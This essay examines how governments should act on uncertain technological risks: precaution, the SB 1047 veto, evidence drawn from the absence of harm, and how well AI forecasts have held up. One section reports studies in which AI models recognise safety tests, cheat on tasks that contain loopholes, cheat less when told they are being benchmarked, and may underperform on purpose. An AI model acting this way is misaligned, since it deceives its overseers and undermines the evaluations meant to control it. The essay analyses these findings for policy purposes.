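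| Chance of a timely response (w) | Original model | Permanent harm | Rule that is hard to repeal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 12% | 6% |
| 50% | 9% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 26% | 17% | 47% | 34% |

With these numbers the two effects largely cancel out, but the result would be different if the harm were ten times worse or the rule were easier to repeal. A government can often make repeal easier. If the early measure expires unless renewed, the added cost may be closer to 1 than to 6.

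Lost benefits can be permanent too. If a regulator delays a good drug for three years, approving it later doesn't help the patients who died in the meantime. Sunstein observes that every loss is in a sense irreversible, since time runs only one way, so calling a harm irreversible isn't enough to justify a decision without also saying how large the harm is.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under uncertainty, and its most widely cited wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

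This weak version removes one excuse for delay, and only where the threat is serious and the measure is worth its cost. It rules out waiting for p to reach 100% but doesn't specify a threshold. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak versions useful truisms, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

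Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists took this position in 1998, when they met at Wingspread in Wisconsin. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, without mentioning how serious the threat was or what the precautions would cost. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, identifies a "super-strong" version in 2002 testimony to the US Congress by the president of Friends of the Earth. Under that version, governments should stop an activity with uncertain but possibly significant harms until science shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that, read literally, this demands more certainty than a criminal court needs to convict.

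Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all" because, he thinks, it forbids everything, including strict regulation. The more usual criticism is that it is too strict. Long testing of new drugs protects patients from bad ones but keeps good ones from people who need them, so a regulator told to avoid any unproven risk can neither require the tests nor waive them. Jonas's rule had the same problem with coal and nuclear power.

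His arsenic example shows how this happens. Around 2001, the US government was considering a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and push people onto private wells, where the water was even worse. The tighter limit could then have exposed some people to more arsenic.

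According to Sunstein, the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, but many people think it does because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, fear new dangers more than familiar ones, and tend to assume that nature is safe.

Some defenders reply that Sunstein reads the principle too literally. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, treats it as a rule about the burden of proof, which requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. That answers the charge of paralysis, since making a firm produce the evidence for a new pesticide doesn't forbid anybody from regulating it. It is also sensible to ask the firm, which is usually best placed to find out. But the rule doesn't help patients waiting for a drug, and its effects depend heavily on how much proof the regulator wants.

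The other reply is to keep the precautionary principle for the worst cases. Sunstein himself accepts something like this in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), which proposes special precautions where harm might be irreversible or catastrophic. Taleb, Read and colleagues go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), basing the whole principle on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. They would leave ordinary dangers to cost-benefit analysis. But if an activity could spread harm through an entire system and destroy it, they would forbid it unless its safety is nearly certain.

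Their main argument is about repetition. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable, but whoever accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After n independent gambles, the chance of ruin is 1 − (0.9999)ⁿ, which is about 63% after 10,000 gambles and 99% after about 46,000. No one can learn from experience here, because the evidence arrives together with the ruin. They answer the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by distinguishing ruin from harm that stays contained. A person who crosses the road may die, but the death doesn't spread to everyone else, and others may become more careful because of it.

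In its limited form this is a good argument, since it explains why a civilisation should refuse gambles that an individual might take. But it is weaker than it looks, because ruin becomes certain only if the risk keeps recurring at about the same size. If each gamble is much safer than the one before, the total risk can stay small forever.

Deciding which dangers qualify is a bigger difficulty. Taleb and colleagues put genetically modified crops in the ruin category but hold that nuclear energy may not belong there. They argue that you don't have to be a biologist to judge this, just as you don't have to be a carpenter to understand roulette. But the case for a ban depends on whether a modified gene could spread and wreck the world's food supply, which is a question about biology. Sunstein wrote in 2024 that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples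 of dangers that call for this treatment.

### How the calculation misleads

The thresholds above look exact, but somebody made up the numbers behind them. The philosopher Jon Elster remarked that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would dream of acting on it. An estimate of p for an unprecedented danger may be no more reliable. Officials can get the answer they want from the formula by choosing p to suit it, such as 30% if they want to act or 1% if they don't.

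Very large losses cause a different problem. With no chance of a timely response, the threshold in the original model is 4 divided by 80% of the loss. If the loss is 100 million instead of 100, the government should act on a probability of one in 20 million. If the loss is infinite, as Taleb and colleagues treat ruin, it should act on any probability above zero, at any finite cost. Anyone could then justify a measure by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. If a new technology has a tiny chance of ending civilisation and a tiny chance of preventing its end, both choices have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better. The loss from human extinction may be enormous, but that is a reason to examine closely whether the probability has any support and what the measure itself might do.

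The model also leaves out the technology's benefits. If acting now delays benefits worth 10, the early measure costs 14 instead of 4. The thresholds then rise to 17.5% with no chance of a timely response, 32% with an even chance and 92% with a 90% chance, so a government that could respond well would hardly ever act first. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the hope that modified crops will prevent famine by comparing it to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. That comparison might be fair if the crops really could cause a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that they could.

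### When nobody can estimate the probability

Even when evidence and past forecasts don't narrow p down, the break-even formula is useful, because a government needs to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. If officials know only that p is between 10% and 40%, they should act when the threshold is 9%. If the threshold is 26%, they can't tell whether to act, and they need either better evidence or a better chance of responding in time. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives a monetary example. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits fall.

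Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't help, because the choice would then depend entirely on an assumption that nobody had any reason to make. In the original model, p would be 50%, and acting now would be better than waiting at every w below 100%.

Another approach, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Acting now costs 24 at worst and waiting costs 100, so maximin favours acting. An article in Lawfare recommends maximin for AI, on the grounds that regulators can't yet quantify the costs and benefits but face a more than trivial risk of catastrophe. Oddly, w makes no difference under this rule, so it favours acting now even for a government that would almost certainly respond in time if it waited.

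The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limits maximin to cases where there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the people choosing care little about what they give up by playing safe. He adds that the threat has to be realistic. In his example, one gamble pays $100 or gets you shot, and another pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who didn't know the odds would take the second.

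Sunstein replies that governments seldom get such easy choices. The third condition is usually the one that fails, and he thinks it fails for AI, because ruling out the worst cases would also rule out extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require a ban, which would be silly. If the technology might bring $10 million or kill a million people, a ban looks much better. Officials can often make these rough comparisons without knowing the odds, although they may still disagree over how to weigh lives against money.

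Kaivanto's approach also starts from the two mistakes, a false alarm and a missed danger, but adds the quality of the evidence. If the expected cost of a false alarm is very small compared with that of a missed danger, the government should stop the technology. If it is very large by comparison, the government should allow the technology. In between, the government should wait and monitor. That middle range exists only because science can to some extent tell real dangers from false ones. If it couldn't, monitoring would be pointless, and the government would have to avoid whichever mistake had the higher expected cost. Kaivanto thinks something similar happens when the public stops trusting scientists. Each group then goes by its own view of the costs, and some demand a ban while others demand no restrictions.

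## Weighing evidence when no harm has been observed

A government that waits and monitors will often see no harm for a while. This may be a sign that there was never any danger, depending on whether a real danger would have caused harm by now and whether anyone would have noticed the harm.

If a million people have eaten a new food additive and none of them fell ill within a day, the fear that it causes acute poisoning is almost certainly unfounded. But a year without extra cancer cases is very weak evidence that the additive doesn't cause cancer, because most cancers take far longer to develop. Cigarettes were popular for decades before lung cancer became common. People can also fail to notice harm that has already happened. Leaded petrol slightly lowered the intelligence of many children, but no doctor could have detected that by examining one child.

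As before, let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let d be the chance that, if it is real, harm would have appeared by now and someone would have noticed. If nobody has observed any harm, the probability of danger falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose a technology is initially given a 10% probability of being dangerous, and no harm has been observed since. That probability drops to about 1% if a dangerous technology would have had a 90% chance of causing observed harm by now, but only to about 9% if the chance was 10%. People who argue over a clean safety record are usually disagreeing about how likely it is that harm would already have been observed if the technology were dangerous.

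### The space shuttle before the *Challenger* disaster

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The shuttle programme's previous 24 flights had all returned their crews safely.

If every flight has the same chance q of losing its crew, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − q)²⁴, which is about 5% when q is 12%. Statisticians working at 95% confidence reject any loss rate that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. After 24 safe flights, they could therefore reject only loss rates above about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to bring that limit down to 1%.

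The 12% is an upper limit, not a best guess. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, a rate of about 1.5% per flight. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 70%, so a clean record was likely even though the shuttle was far too dangerous to use as an airliner.

Even the 12% limit holds only if conditions stay the same from one flight to the next, and *Challenger* took off in colder weather than any shuttle before it. The cold stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets, and one of them failed. Counting lost crews also left out the best evidence available, the damaged seals that engineers had found after earlier flights. Some of those engineers argued against launching in the cold.

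The assumption that past safety predicts future safety is much weaker for a fast-improving technology than it was for NASA, which flew the same kind of vehicle each time. AI developers release a more capable model every few months, and people then give it more to do. If today's model can't help a novice build a weapon, years of safe use are almost no evidence about the safety of a successor that can. The old record is still useful for judging dangers that don't grow with capability, but those are rarely the ones people worry about most.

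### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, California legislators faced the question of what to infer from the absence of observed harm. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm, such as by helping someone create a biological weapon or attack the power grid, and to put safeguards in place. Both houses passed the bill, although no AI system had yet caused harm on that scale.

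Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he didn't rule out a law for California alone (Newsom, 2024). But he insisted that such a law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous thirty days.

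Newsom's main objection was about which models the bill covered and had little to do with missing evidence. He thought it picked the wrong ones because it went by size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and the public would then have a false sense of security. This worry is reasonable, but it is also a forecast, and he gave no more evidence for it than the bill's supporters had given for theirs.

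Senator Scott Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The blog thezvi argued more specifically that the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. Newsom had written in his veto message that safety protocols must be adopted, so it was hard to see what further evidence he needed before requiring them.

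Newsom did try to get evidence. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced work with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most capable models and their risks.

### How much evidence a law needs

Five days before the veto, Li and sixteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), which became the best-known case for waiting. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They thought a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

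The statement is right that a government should want better evidence before it takes a step it can't easily undo. In the earlier example with invented numbers, making a rule hard to repeal raised the probability at which a government should act from 9% to 20%, given an even chance of a timely response. But the prospect of permanent harm lowers this threshold, and the statement gives that less attention. It also doesn't specify how high the standard should be or which policies count as highly committal. A duty to write a safety plan commits a government to much less than a ban on large models does, and someone could accept the whole statement and still have supported SB 1047.

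The researchers also wanted governments to act. They supported more disclosure by developers, monitoring of harm after release, and an early-warning system, because they expected much riskier models soon. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible findings with policy responses, so that people who disagree about what AI will do could still agree on how to respond to each finding if it emerged.

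By July 2025 many of the same researchers, with several new colleagues, had made this case more forcefully. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they told policymakers not to sit idle while evidence was limited. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith.

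*Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, argued that ideally nobody will ever see evidence of an AI catastrophe, because the evidence would be the catastrophe itself. More research can't remove that problem, but there can still be evidence about the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as a model that can walk an amateur through making a weapon. *Transformer* therefore also favoured deciding in advance which abilities should lead to which restrictions.

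### Marginal risk

The 2024 statement recommended that researchers study marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He thought the discussion of those risks still consisted mostly of research questions and hypotheticals.

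There are good reasons for this view. A rule about AI can at best remove the risk that AI adds. If a criminal can find a recipe in a library, stopping a chatbot from repeating it doesn't protect anyone. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, from Casado's firm a16z, points out that laws on crime, civil rights and consumer protection still apply to people who break them with AI. Badly aimed rules can also do damage, as Casado thinks happens when governments demand back doors in encrypted phones.

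He also cited two false alarms. Many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. Others had feared that faked videos would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. The GPT-2 case is stronger evidence, because millions of people had used more powerful models, and somebody would probably have noticed if GPT-2 had been as dangerous as some feared. The election case is less certain, since a fake that changed a few thousand votes might leave no trace. Neither case shows much about models that can do things GPT-2 couldn't.

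Casado's definition of marginal risk is also narrower than the researchers'. He defined it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, and gave computer worms as an example. A tool that made ordinary fraud ten times more common might not count under his definition, because fraud is old, but it would count heavily under the researchers'.

The result of a risk assessment also depends on the baseline. Suppose each new model raises some risk by 10% over the model before it. Each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times what it was. Someone who compares every model with its predecessor could approve all ten, while someone who compares the tenth with a search engine might stop it. The search engine seems the fairer baseline, because the risk added by earlier models also comes from AI.

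Casado would leave the rules alone until people reach "a reasonable understanding" of marginal risk. The biggest weakness of this position is that he gives nobody the job of reaching that understanding and doesn't describe a finding that would satisfy him. If the companies that hold most of the information have no duty to share it, reaching that understanding could take a very long time.

### Whether the evidence is biased

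Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is skewed as well as incomplete, so a government that relies on it will systematically overlook certain dangers.

Casper and colleagues start with companies' failure to disclose problems. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes became hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Lawyers may advise companies not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns about engineers emailing a supervisor when they spot a possible liability in a design, because the email may later help the other side in court. A company that follows this advice might never create a written record of a danger.

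Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can test fairly easily whether a model insults an ethnic group, and train it to stop. Subtler prejudice in how the model describes people is much harder to detect and often remains after this training. One review also found that many tests of "harmlessness" mostly measured a model's general capability.

Unprecedented harms have no record, and Casper and colleagues use *Challenger* as their example. They count nine earlier successes, all flights of that orbiter. Nine successful flights support even less confidence than the shuttle fleet's 24, since they are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 28%.

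The last source of bias is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had worked for a big technology company or taken its money. They compare this to a public health conference on smoking where tobacco firms paid for the event and many of the speakers.

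To reinforce the comparison, they print three quotations that are hard to tell apart, leave out the names, and ask readers to guess who said each one and what it was about. The first is from a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act against tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. The second is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against drastic action on the climate. The third is from a 2024 letter to Newsom about SB 1047 from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress.

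The exercise is effective, but tobacco is a better guide to how companies treat evidence they dislike than to whether AI is dangerous. The doctor was wrong in 1965 because good evidence already existed. Studies in the early 1950s had linked smoking to lung cancer, one in 1954 had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and the Surgeon General had confirmed the link in 1964. Someone who said the same about a false alarm would have been right. In 2024 nobody had comparable data on deaths from AI.

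The evidence may also be biased towards overstating the danger. A company that wants its product to look powerful has some reason to publicise alarming abilities, and researchers who build tests to provoke bad behaviour will find more of it than ordinary users do. Casper and colleagues make a good case that the evidence is poor, but poor evidence doesn't by itself make a danger more likely. It is a reason to get better evidence, which is mostly what they propose. They want process regulation, which covers how developers work and includes duties to register models and report incidents. They argue that ignorance can justify delaying rules on what developers may build, but makes rules that produce information more urgent.

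### Motives and arguments

Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 statement of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its seventeen signatories, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several AI companies, had business ties that it didn't disclose. A note added in October 2024 said that some affiliations were missing but didn't name them. The signatories should have disclosed these ties. Many of them wrote about the subject again in July 2025, and that time they listed their company positions.

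But the ties don't refute the statement. Whether hard-to-reverse laws need stronger evidence doesn't depend on who makes the claim, and a reader can check the reasoning without knowing who paid the author. Casado's admission of bias doesn't weaken his argument about marginal risk either. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said at a conference in December 2024, according to Fortune (2024), adding that people like him should have a voice but shouldn't drive the conversation.

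Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word for something. If a developer reports that it searched its records and found no serious misuse, outsiders usually can't check, and they can sensibly ask what the developer stood to lose by finding some. A regulator can consider arguments from anyone, but should want independent confirmation of facts that only an interested party can see.

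*Transformer* offers a fair test of sincerity, which is to ask people who call for evidence what evidence would change their minds. It suggests that those who refuse to answer may want no regulation at all. Casado does less well on this test than Bommasani and colleagues, who pass reasonably well because their blueprint was meant to contain such answers.

### Whether predictions count as evidence

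Newsom received his analysis in June 2025. Li led the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers. So some of the people who had asked for a high standard of evidence now had to explain what evidence they would accept.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, hold that evidence-based policy includes "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", and they count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode, they write, to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They contrast AI with medicine, where policymakers can often insist on randomised trials because the underlying science is more mature.

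The California report's best historical case is energy. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil scientists later modelled the warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to the report, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. A government that accepted only observed damage as evidence would have ignored the industry's own forecasts, which turned out to be good.

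The internet is another of their cases. Specialists were writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised between 5% and 10% of them in a day. By then the network's basic design was hard to change, and many of the weaknesses remained.

After the California report, it is hard to argue that a policy lacks evidence merely because nobody has been hurt yet. Newsom had asked for an analysis of trajectories, which are partly forecasts.

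The report mostly broadens the meaning of "evidence". It doesn't address the harder questions of how much weight a simulation deserves against a record of no observed harm, or how strong the combined evidence must be before a state acts. The nuclear example makes the problem look easier than it is. Physicists could predict the explosion because they understood the chain reaction and had measured its main steps. No theory of how AI might escape human control is nearly as well tested, so a prediction based on one deserves less trust, even if both predictions count as evidence.

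The report's historical cases are also lopsided. In tobacco, energy and internet security, warnings were correct and people acted too late. In the three shorter cases, pesticides, building codes and seat belts, regulation worked. None of the six involves a false alarm or a rule that did more harm than good. They show how warnings get missed, but not how often a warning like the present one turns out to be right. Bommasani and colleagues do caution that AI may not follow the same path, and they take no position on any particular law.

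A good way to compare different kinds of evidence is to ask how much likelier a result would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. Suppose a danger has a probability of 10%, and a simulation predicts disaster 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. A prediction of disaster then raises the probability to about 31%. If the simulation's builders could have made it predict disaster whether or not the danger was real, the result shouldn't change the estimate. The same goes for a historical comparison that someone chose because of how it ended.

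More direct evidence arrived in the nine months between the veto and the California report. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own field. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards as a precaution. These results concern ability rather than harm, but they bear on marginal risk because a search engine can't answer a virologist's practical questions better than another virologist can. Anyone who had said in 2024 that the marginal risks were only hypothetical would have needed to reconsider within a year.

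### Tests that a model can recognise

Much of this newer evidence comes from tests, and models have become better at telling tests from real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their American rivals. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's work with models before their release indicates that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are also weakening.

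A passed test works like a clean safety record, except that d is now the chance that a dangerous model would fail the test. If d is 90%, a pass lowers a 10% probability of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model can usually detect the test and behave safely until it ends, d might be only 10%, and a pass would lower the probability only to about 9%.

However, a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and worsened it if the purpose was wrong. In this study's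 data, the tests made models look less safe than they were, so a regulator who relied on the tests might have raised a false alarm.

A smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a forum post based on a couple of days' work, peralice (2026) tested one of Anthropic's newest models on a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% against 53%). The new model hardly cheated on most of the other traps, and peralice briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, until the model cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have a loophole.

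The two findings may be compatible. A line about measuring behaviour strongly hints to the model what the test is for, and Hsu and Arnesen found that this kind of information changes results. If so, testers should worry most about tests whose purpose is easy to guess, which is often the case with safety tests.

A high score on a test of ability is still good evidence that a model has the ability, because it can't answer hard questions about viruses correctly without the knowledge. A low score has become weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because a model can do badly on purpose. Developers increasingly monitor how models behave outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and in use, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Real use has also started to provide evidence, including incidents in 2026 in which AI agents didn't behave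 as their developers intended.

### What to ask when someone says there is no evidence

Lofgren and her colleagues wrote in their letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons.

1. **Evidence of what?** The letter was about harm that had already happened, and on that it was right. Whether models were getting better at the skills such harm would require is a separate matter, and there the evidence was already growing.
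2. **Would the harm have appeared by now?** Probably not. Many people who feared such harm expected it from later models, so a clean record in 2024 was what they would have predicted too.
3. **Who has looked, and what could they see?** Developers held most of the test results and records of use. An outsider who found nothing may simply have had no access.
4. **Has the technology changed since anyone looked?** By the following June, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reported that their models were at or near levels of ability that they themselves considered dangerous.
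5. **Can other people check the claim?** If they can, the speaker's interests hardly matter. If they can't, a regulator should ask for the underlying data.
6. **What finding would be enough, and whose job is it to look for it?** If it is nobody's job, the evidence can stay missing indefinitely. It is fair to ask people who raise alarms a similar question, because a warning that no result could ever weaken doesn't rest on evidence either.
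7. **Could that finding arrive before the harm does?** With a slow poison it often can. With an engineered pandemic, the first proof that a model can help cause one might be the outbreak, so a government that wants to act in time has to accept some other kind of evidence.

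## Checking how reliable forecasts are

When the first proof of a danger might be the disaster itself, the evidence a government can get in time is often a forecast. Some people forecast much better than others, and there are good ways to identify them. But these methods work best for common events in the near future, and the forecasts that matter most in governing a new technology are often about rare, distant events.

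### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen 30% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

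The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes account of both problems. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. Forecasters who believe an event is 70% likely can expect 0.21 if they say so and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101, when the best human forecasters at the time had 0.081 on the same test. Scores can be compared only on the same questions, because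 anyone can get a good score by sticking to easy ones.

### What Tetlock found

Much of what people know about expert forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going, and wondered what made them experts. From 1984 to 2003, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living.

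On average, the forecasters did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming a trend would continue. Their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

Tetlock's second project was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, he and his colleagues entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting contest run by an American intelligence research agency. About an hour of training in probability made people measurably more accurate, and the best 2% or so, whom he called superforecasters, mostly stayed good from one year to the next. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, adds that teams consistently beat individuals in its randomised trials.

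So forecasting is a skill that people can partly learn. But most of the contest's questions closed within a year. If a technology will take ten years to spread, a regulator needs forecasts that far ahead, and even superforecasters have hardly any record of making them.

### The 2022 tournament

The best attempt to extend the record is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions ranged from the next few years to the end of the century.

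By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of these questions had known answers. The table gives some of the results. Its first four rows show the probability each group had given to what actually happened. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests general academic knowledge, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
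|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

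AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Climate experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there the experts were further off. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress, and this expectation was closer to the truth for AI than for climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, so the AI results alone are not a good reason for governments to trust the experts more.

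Individual members of both groups did no better than forecasts that simply assumed no change or extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual's, but the median still didn't beat extending the trend.

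### Todd's review

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of AI forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

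Todd had expected faster AI progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

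The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

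He blames two mistakes for most of his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. On the curve that AI scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can mean that large ones will follow.

Todd chose which forecasts to review, and they all come from one period in which AI sped up. The most enthusiastic forecasters will look most accurate in such a period, whether or not they understood why progress was speeding up. Company leaders had an advantage because they knew about models they hadn't released yet, but they would also have had commercial reasons to be optimistic if progress had stalled.

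Even the boldest forecasts were too cautious in some respects. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an extremely rapid rise to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July. But by Todd's figures, the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

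### When forecasts become cheap

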